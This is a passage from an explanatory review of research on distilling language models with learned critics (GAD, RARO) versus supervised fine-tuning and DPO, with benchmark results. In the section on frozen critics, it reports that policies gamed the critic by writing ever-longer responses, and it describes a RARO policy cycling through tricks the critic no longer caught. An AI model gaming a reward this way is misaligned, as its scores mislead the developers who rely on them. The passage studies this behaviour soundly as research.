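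### Do critics beat supervised fine-tuning?

Chi and colleagues collected responses from GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts and used them to train students of 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o then scored responses to 500 held-out prompts. The teacher scored 51.7, while the largest student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD. GAD also did best for the other four students. In almost all the human comparisons, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

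A student that outscores its teacher must differ from it in some way. The largest GAD student wrote longer responses, averaging 439 tokens compared with the teacher's 329 and the supervised student's 319, and AI judges may favour length. Chi and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose responses had acceptable lengths, which could inflate the results.

RARO has a clearer test because a program can check answers to math problems. The table shows accuracy on Countdown, where the task is to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 problems. The last row shows how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the original. The DPO column shows the best reported results for the method with three rounds.

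| Task and model size | Supervised | DPO | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

Much of RARO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning comes from reasoning. On Countdown, RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096. The supervised model scored 40.7% at every limit because it had learned only to state answers. The comparison therefore tests both a different loss and a way of learning to reason without demonstrations of reasoning. RARO also needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a checker.

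Wiliński and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter policy on 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adult or child readers. Supervised fine-tuning won 79.0% of comparisons against the original model, excluding ties. Adversarial training won 72.1% without supervised fine-tuning and 85.8% after it, while DPO after supervised fine-tuning won 82.0%. Starting close to the demonstrations also helped GAD, whose seven-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the supervised stage and 49.7 without it.

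### Is the critic a reusable reward?

A critic can also choose among finished responses without further training. Cai and colleagues generated 16 answers to each problem and used RARO's critic to select one through a knockout tournament. This raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%, so the critic had learned something about correctness as well as style. Wiliński and colleagues had a weaker result. Their critic separated demonstrations from another model's responses well, but ranking responses by the same model is a different task, and the response it ranked highest out of 16 beat a random one only 58.2% of the time.

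Training a policy on a frozen critic is a harder test, and in both attempts the policy learned to exploit the critic by writing long responses. In the GAD experiments, this began after about 300 steps, with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With the critic of Wiliński and colleagues, average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The critic then scored the policy's responses above the demonstrations more than 90% of the time, but the policy's win rate against the original model was only 58.1%. Because the critic used named features, Wiliński and colleagues could trace the problem to its positive weights on length. Without the length feature, the policy trained on a frozen critic had a win rate of 83.7%, close to the 84.6% with refitting.

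Errors in the critic are only part of the explanation. Chi and colleagues list a penalty weight of 0.001. With a weight this small, even a perfect frozen critic would push the student far past the teacher, towards the responses with the highest density ratio. Their rescaling of scores changes the exact exponent, but the penalty is still very weak.

Refitting prevented the runaway lengths in both studies. Chi and colleagues report that GAD stayed stable for thousands of steps, but *SODA* (2026) reports severe instability and high memory use, and proposes preference optimisation as a less resource-intensive substitute. Refitting can also fail if the critic forgets earlier tricks. In RARO, the policy learned to cycle through tricks that the critic no longer recognised, until the critic rated every comparison a tie. Drawing half of the critic's examples from earlier policies stopped this on the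 mathematics tasks, but rewards still oscillated in poetry. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also keeps old samples, and lets its critic influence the policy only when a separate checker has accepted the response.

A refitted critic is less useful for training a new policy, because its score becomes constant as the current policy approaches the demonstrations. In the experiment of Wiliński and colleagues, the refitted critic ended up ranking a demonstration above a policy response only 54% of the time. If the response's probability can be computed, adding log π − log π_ref back to the logit could recover a lasting reward. But once π = p, that reward is just log(π/π_ref), which anyone with the two models could compute without a critic.
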